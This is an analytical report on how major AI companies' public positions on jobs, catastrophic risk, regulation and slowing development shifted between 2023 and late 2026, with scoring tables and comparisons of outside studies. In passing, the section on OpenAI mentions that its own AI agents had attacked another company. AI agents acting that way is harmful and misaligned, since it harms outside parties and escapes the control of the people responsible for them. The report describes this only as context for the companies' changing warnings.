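While warnings about self-improving AI grew in mid-2026, several executives became more reassuring about jobs. Altman had told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong", because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, but he now stressed that a task was not a job. Lehane had said in 2025 that companies should be "really straight up" about who might lose work. By June 2026, he was complaining that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible".

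Gizmodo, which collected these statements, suspects that the companies were trying to calm opposition, particularly to data centers. This is plausible, because local protests can stop a data center from being built. Altman's explanation, that the evidence changed, also deserves some weight because he was comparing a forecast with what had happened. Lehane's remark is harder to explain by changed evidence, because he argued only that making the predictions had consequences, not that they were false. That spring, attackers had targeted Altman's home twice in two days, which may have made such consequences seem more real.

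Amodei's statements about jobs changed less than those of OpenAI's leaders. He wrote in June that he had warned about jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, not because he wanted to be a "prophet of doom". He also said that Anthropic tried to help customers do more with the staff they had. He still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, and proposed wage insurance and long-term income support. AI's general unpopularity affected Anthropic too, so it can't fully explain why OpenAI's leaders became so much more optimistic about work.

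### Plans to sell shares

Share sales are difficult to assess as a cause because people use them to predict opposite things. A company about to sell shares might exaggerate how powerful its models are in order to attract investors, or it might play down dangers that could frighten buyers or lead to strict laws. If both kinds of statement count as evidence that the company was motivated by the sale, no statement can count as evidence against that explanation.

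OpenAI was reassuring about jobs and alarming about self-improvement at about the time it confidentially filed to go public in June. A critic could read the two messages together as a sales pitch for a product that is powerful enough to transform the world but won't put the customer's employees out of work. That explanation is somewhat plausible, but it is less convincing when the warnings come with paused training and requests for rules that could delay products, since neither helps to sell shares.

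Companies' positions in September 2026 do not fit a simple commercial pattern either:

| Company | Share sale | Coordinated slower development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expected within weeks | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | Filed in June; postponed to 2027 | Supported it |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, which had gone public | Musk supported it |
| Google | Parent company long since public | Hassabis supported it |
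| Meta | Long since public | Zuckerberg opposed it |

In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. He also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to stop development. The delay would be stronger evidence of sacrifice if OpenAI had originally planned to list much earlier, but its finance chief was already aiming for 2027, according to an October 2025 report cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI may have given up a chance to sell early, but the delay did not push the sale past its earlier target.

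A related suspicion, that OpenAI wanted everyone to slow down because it was losing, fits poorly with how its rivals behaved. Altman admitted in August that OpenAI was behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, and Anthropic had overtaken it with annualised revenue above $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion at OpenAI, ThePrint reported. A struggling company would benefit if its rivals waited. But Anthropic was ahead and asked for a slowdown more insistently than OpenAI did, while Meta, which was still catching up, refused one.

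### Why the same events moved OpenAI more

The proposed causes differ in how well anyone has documented them and in which changes they can explain:

| Cause | Basis for the claim | What it helps to explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US administration | Timing | Altman's retreat from licensing; talk of dominance | Competitive language began earlier |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Anthropic cited it | More argument about China | Companies drew different conclusions |
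| Capital, chips and power | Companies' own requests | More talk of infrastructure | Needs were greater when warnings returned |
| Departures from OpenAI | Timing | Quieter warnings at OpenAI alone | The warnings came back |
| New capabilities | Amodei, Pachocki and Lehane cited them | Return of warnings from spring 2026 | Meta drew another conclusion |
| Incidents | OpenAI and Amodei cited them | Support for slowing down soon | Warnings had already returned |
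| Staff pressure | Timing | Perhaps the dates of some statements | OpenAI helped to word the letter |
| Public opinion and elections | Mostly timing | Softer language about jobs | Warnings continued after the vote |
| Share sales | Timing | Little on their own | They can predict opposite statements |

New capabilities and incidents are the best-supported explanation for the changes in 2026, because the companies named them, the dates fit, and some of what the companies disclosed was against their interest. There is less evidence for 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation for those years is a combination of a friendly government that was deregulating, OpenAI's desire for more infrastructure, and the departure of people who might have objected.

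OpenAI would have changed its position less if it had started from one like Anthropic's or Zuckerberg's, since both could accept alarming news without changing their account of the danger. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would sound the alarm if the evidence became bad enough, so Mythos and the summer's break-ins strengthened a view it already held. Zuckerberg feared concentrated power most, so the more capable models became, the more reason he saw to distribute them widely.

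OpenAI had committed itself to less. Since early 2023 it had stressed both the danger and the benefits, without ever deciding how much danger should outweigh how much benefit. Its leaders could therefore sincerely emphasize opportunity when the government wanted data centers, and danger after its own AI agents had attacked another company.

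## Which companies moved furthest, and whether their views converged

OpenAI's changes of emphasis were the most visible, but they are easy to exaggerate because people mostly remember Altman's most striking sentences. A few outside researchers have compared company statements more systematically, but none has covered every main company over the whole period, so a comparison also has to draw on what the leaders said at particular dates.

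### Word counts at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one term, and added up the uses of each term by year. They also used software to sort common phrases by meaning, and read the documents that mentioned ethics themselves. These are some of their totals for the website:

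| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | To July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Use of safety and risk terms rose steeply after 2022 and peaked in 2024. The 2025 column covers only about seven months, which exaggerates the drop that year. At the same rate, a full year would have had about 550 uses of the safety terms and 340 of "risk". In OpenAI's research papers, the same terms peaked earlier, in 2019 and 2023.

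These counts are not a reliable measure of alarm. OpenAI's were highest in 2024, the year it opposed California's SB 1047 and Altman wrote about keeping democratic AI ahead of authoritarian AI. The totals are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the rise may come from a company with more products writing more articles. The meaning of the words also changed. In 2023 and 2024, "safety" often appeared in phrases about risk and committees, and by 2025 in phrases about checks and testing, which Wilfley and colleagues read as a sign of compliance and evaluation. A company can use the word often because it is worried, has a testing department, or wants to reassure customers.

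The most obviously misleading count in the data is the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017, a year when OpenAI was not lobbying heavily. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

"Governance" may be more informative. Its use fell while OpenAI was retreating from licensing, although the numbers are small. Using or omitting a word once can also matter more than its effect on the totals suggests. Altman did not use "safety" in his written Senate testimony of May 2025, a year in which the website used it and its variants hundreds of times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

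### Comparing other companies

Wilfley and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the exercise for the rest of the industry. The nearest existing studies use different kinds of text. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), covers newspapers, social media and interviews with AI professionals. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines 444 sentences about AI risk from the annual filings of 50 American companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and filed no such reports. Annual reports can also be vague. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) classifies only about a third of the 2025 disclosures about adopting AI as substantive.

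The advice that companies sent the White House in March 2025 allows a fairer comparison, since they were all answering the same request. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the 10,068 responses that the government published. They had a language model give each response up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate", and read 45 responses closely themselves. Their main results for the large developers were:

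- OpenAI and Meta were accelerationists, who want rapid development and little regulation.
- Anthropic was both a safety advocate and a "national security hawk".
- Microsoft combined support for responsible AI, based on voluntary standards, with an emphasis on national security.
- Google shared Microsoft's interest in transparency and risk-based rules, but sided with the accelerationists against state laws.

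xAI was not among the companies they examined. The labels also depend on some debatable choices. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of them. The researchers' instructions also told the model to apply the national security label to any response that stressed American leadership in a global contest. The White House had asked for ideas on American leadership, so companies that answered in its terms were more likely to get the label.

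In early 2025 the companies agreed more on how to present their proposals to the government than on what to ask for. Tech Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all presented their proposals in terms of national security, with much emphasis on China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also both wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. But Carvão and colleagues found almost no advocacy for safety in the industry apart from Anthropic's.

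### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The only measure that covers all the main companies more than once is in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The institute records whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves with evidence. It considers how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. It counts blog posts, testimony and signed statements, but not technical papers or safety frameworks.

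The table compares the Future of Life Institute's wording on this indicator in the winter 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November, and the summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June. Expert reviewers give one grade for information sharing, based on this indicator and nine others on matters such as incident reports and voluntary codes, so the indicator has no grade of its own.

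| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular, proactive warnings | Sharper warnings, weaker company commitments | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | Occasional warnings; Altman slightly more optimistic | The same | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | Its leaders warn; company communications rarely do; Google's leaders do not | Its leaders warn; Google's do not | C to B- |
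| Meta | Rarely addresses extreme risk | Muted in the past, with increasing emphasis | D- to D+ |
| xAI | Musk warns; the company does not | The same | C to D |
| DeepSeek | Staff increasingly engaged | Staff a little more engaged | C- to D- |
| Z.ai | Leaders engaged; the company silent | The same | C- to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely engaged | The same | D+ to D |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Leaders dismiss extreme risk | D- |

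The institute's grades changed more than its descriptions of the companies, so the grades are a poor measure of how a company's warnings changed. xAI's grade fell from C to D although the institute repeated its description of the company almost word for word. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, which is one of the ten indicators.

Meta's description changed most, but the evidence for the new description is weak. The institute cites Meta's new safety framework, although its own definition excludes such documents. It also quotes a warning about bioweapons that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote before he joined the company. The institute dropped a dismissive remark by LeCun because he had left. These changes show that Meta had hired someone who took extreme risk more seriously, but not yet that Zuckerberg had changed his mind. His August essay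 came after the cut-off.

The cut-off also affects OpenAI, whose description predates Pachocki's warning in September. The institute's finding that Altman had become more optimistic depends on the starting year. It quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, and his later softening looks larger from that point than from 2023. In the winter edition's summary, the Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had spoken more explicitly about existential risk, while the entry on OpenAI described Altman's growing optimism. Both can be true, because OpenAI's warning that November was graver than Altman's essay in June.

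The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) already described Anthropic's leaders as regular and proactive communicators about risk. A year later, the institute found that their warnings had sharpened, and reported that Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. But it also criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause in the same period.

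The institute also gives companies credit for agreeing with its own open letter. The dated quotations it collected are more useful for measuring change than its grades.

### Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai

That open letter is the superintelligence statement of October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. This goes well beyond the extinction statement, which contained no specific policy proposal. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed it, but none of those companies' leaders had.

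Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only chief executive among the nine companies to sign. By that measure he went further than Amodei, who has rejected a pause. But Z.ai hardly mentions extreme risk in its corporate communications. It signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a safety framework in June 2026. The institute's reviewers thought its approach to existential safety amounted to waiting for instructions from the government, and called this "complete passivity". Zhang's signature is good evidence of what he was willing to endorse in public, but not of how his company would behave.

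DeepSeek's silence is even harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. In late 2025 a DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. He mainly worried that machines would take over all work, which is a serious harm but not an extreme risk like mass death or loss of control.

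Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been consistent. In 2024 he called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor", and in February 2026 he said that warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics". He was more worried that AI would influence how people think and vote, and he suspected large companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would shut out smaller ones. When Mistral received a failing grade, the company told Axios that the index penalised open models, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe was itself a risk. Mistral's argument is close to Zuckerberg's, and it serves the company's interests as a smaller developer that gives away its models.

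Microsoft has moved little. The journalist Lovely begins a compilation of technology executives' remarks on existential risk with an interview Satya Nadella gave *WIRED* in June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement appeared without his signature. In March 2025 Microsoft asked the White House to fund work on standards and to use American models in defence and intelligence. In July 2026 Nadella welcomed Hassabis's plan for regulation but praised it in terms of "innovation and choice", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Supporting some rules did not require him to adopt anyone else's account of the danger.

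### The main companies at four dates

The next table shows where the five main companies stood on the four questions from the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Google has two rows because Hassabis and Pichai often said different things. The table covers four periods, which are February to November 2023, February to May 2025, January to August 2026, and September to early December 2026. Each entry gives the latest clear public position that the company or one of its senior leaders took in that period. The table omits joint pledges by companies because nearly everyone signed them. A dash means there is no clear statement to enter, though the company may still have had a view.

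| Question and company | Mid-2023 | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst harm named** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Extinction | Mass-casualty weapons, autonomous AI | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Anthropic | Threat to humanity | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Extinction | Loss of control | Loss of control | – |
| Google | Loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons | Unequal access, jobs | – |
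| Meta | Dismissed extreme risk | – | Loss of control | – |
| xAI | Extinction | – | Extinction | – |
| **Nearness or likelihood** | | | | |
| OpenAI | – | AGI by January 2029 | AI doing much of its research by March 2028 | Soon, with no date |
| Anthropic | Two to three years | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | Risks "clearly here" | 6 to 12 months |
| Google DeepMind | Next few generations of models | AGI in a "handful of years" | – | – |
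| Google | "At some point" | – | – | – |
| Meta | Many years away | – | – | – |
| xAI | Chance "above zero" | – | – | – |
| **Role of the state** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Can stop a model (3) | Some rules (1) | Compulsory tests (2) | Compulsory tests (2) |
| Anthropic | Can stop a model (3) | Disclosure rules (1) | Can stop a model (3) | Can stop a model (3) |
| Google DeepMind | Expert panel (0) | Some rules (1) | Outside tests (2?) | – |
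| Google | – | Voluntary tests (0) | Some rules (1) | – |
| Meta | Against restrictive rules (0) | No new duties (0) | No new duties (0) | No new duties (0) |
| xAI | – | – | Outside tests (2?) | – |
| **Speed** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Slow down at critical points (1) | Against slowing (0) | Slow down if needed (1) | Slow down now (2) |
| Anthropic | Slow down if safety requires it (1) | – | Slow down if needed (1) | Slow down now (2) |
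| Google DeepMind | – | – | Slow down if others do (1) | Slow down now (2) |
| Google | – | Against slowing (0) | – | – |
| Meta | Against slowing (0) | – | Against slowing (0) | Against slowing (0) |
| xAI | Pause for six months (2) | – | – | Slow down now (2) |

On the role of the state, 0 means no new legal duties for developers, 1 means rules such as compulsory disclosure, 2 means compulsory outside tests that leave the final decision to the developer, and 3 means a government or international authority can stop a model. On speed, 0 means opposing a slowdown, 1 means accepting one later or under conditions, and 2 means asking for one now. The question marks concern Hassabis's July 2026 plan, which Musk called "a good starting point". Axios reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic also praised the plan, saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. It is less clear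 how far the tests would bind a developer.

A few entries come from sources that give only approximate dates. For instance, the institute dates Hassabis's "handful of years" only to 2025. Some important statements, such as Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025, also fall outside the periods.

### Total and net movement

Meta changed its position on harm the most, from ridiculing extreme risk to listing loss of control among the dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not change theirs. Google's corporate leaders named milder harms in 2025 and early 2026 than Pichai had in 2023, although that comparison relies on one remark in a television interview.

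Statements about how near the risks were cannot be ranked, because the speakers were forecasting different things. Some of the apparent change also comes from the passing of time. By 2026, the two to three years in Amodei's first forecast had passed, so he sounded more urgent although his forecast had hardly changed.

For the other two questions, total movement is the sum of every step between one date and the next, and net movement is the difference between the first and last entries. A company that retreats two steps and then returns has a total movement of four and a net movement of zero.

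| Company | State, total | State, net | Speed, total | Speed, net | Both, total | Both, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | -1 | 3 | +1 | 6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 5 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | +2 | 1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 1 | +1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts upward and downward movements alike. OpenAI moved the most in total, but Google DeepMind had the largest net movement, mainly because Hassabis started with a modest proposal for an expert panel and ended with a plan for testing. OpenAI returned most of the way to its starting point, so its net movement is a third of its total.

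Anthropic's high total on the role of the state is more surprising. In 2023 Amodei asked for tests that models would have to pass, then settled for disclosure rules, and later asked for a government veto. The totals don't reflect an important difference from OpenAI, which is that Anthropic stopped asking for government power to block a model, whereas Altman argued against it. If Anthropic's conditional request for compulsory tests in March 2025 is scored as a 2, its total for both questions falls from 5 to 3.

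Two other choices affect these figures. OpenAI's final entry on the role of the state is based on Lehane's statement of 9 September rather than Pachocki's stricter one from three days earlier. Using Pachocki's statement would raise OpenAI's total to 7 and lower its net movement to 1. If Hassabis's plan were counted as only general rules, Google DeepMind's net movement would be 2, the same as OpenAI's. In all of these cases, OpenAI has the highest total, and Google DeepMind has the highest net movement or ties for it.

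Missing entries also affect the two measures differently. Each additional statement can raise a company's total but never lower it, so OpenAI, which has an entry at all four dates on both questions, had the most chances to record a change. Net movement avoids this problem but depends heavily on the first entry. xAI's zero is the least informative because Musk called for a pause in 2023 and a slower pace in 2026, but built a frontier developer in between.

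### Agreement on danger, disagreement on powers and pace

The main companies' stated views on the danger converged, mostly because Meta's leaders stopped dismissing it, although Zuckerberg still worried more about concentrated power. Mistral's leaders were sceptical throughout.

The companies for which there is evidence were closest on the role of the state in early 2025, when they were asking for the least regulation. Their positions ranged only from 0 to 1, and none was asking for the government to have the power to stop models. By mid-2026, the return of the warnings had widened the range to 0 to 3.

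The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had converged on testing by July 2026, when Axios reported that they shared the same diagnosis and very similar remedies. But only Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that failed a test. That September, all five companies agreed to independent checks in a voluntary White House accord, though such checks are much easier to accept than a government power to block releases.

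Opinion on speed became more polarised. In late 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk scored 2 and Zuckerberg scored 0, with nobody recorded in between. A month earlier, in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman still appeared to support both restricting dangerous models and spreading access to them.

The four who agreed had not settled how much to slow down. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the calls for an option to slow down or pause and found that they all depended on several well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. No company had offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. Anthropic partly answered that criticism in November by unilaterally delaying its next model, though only by weeks.
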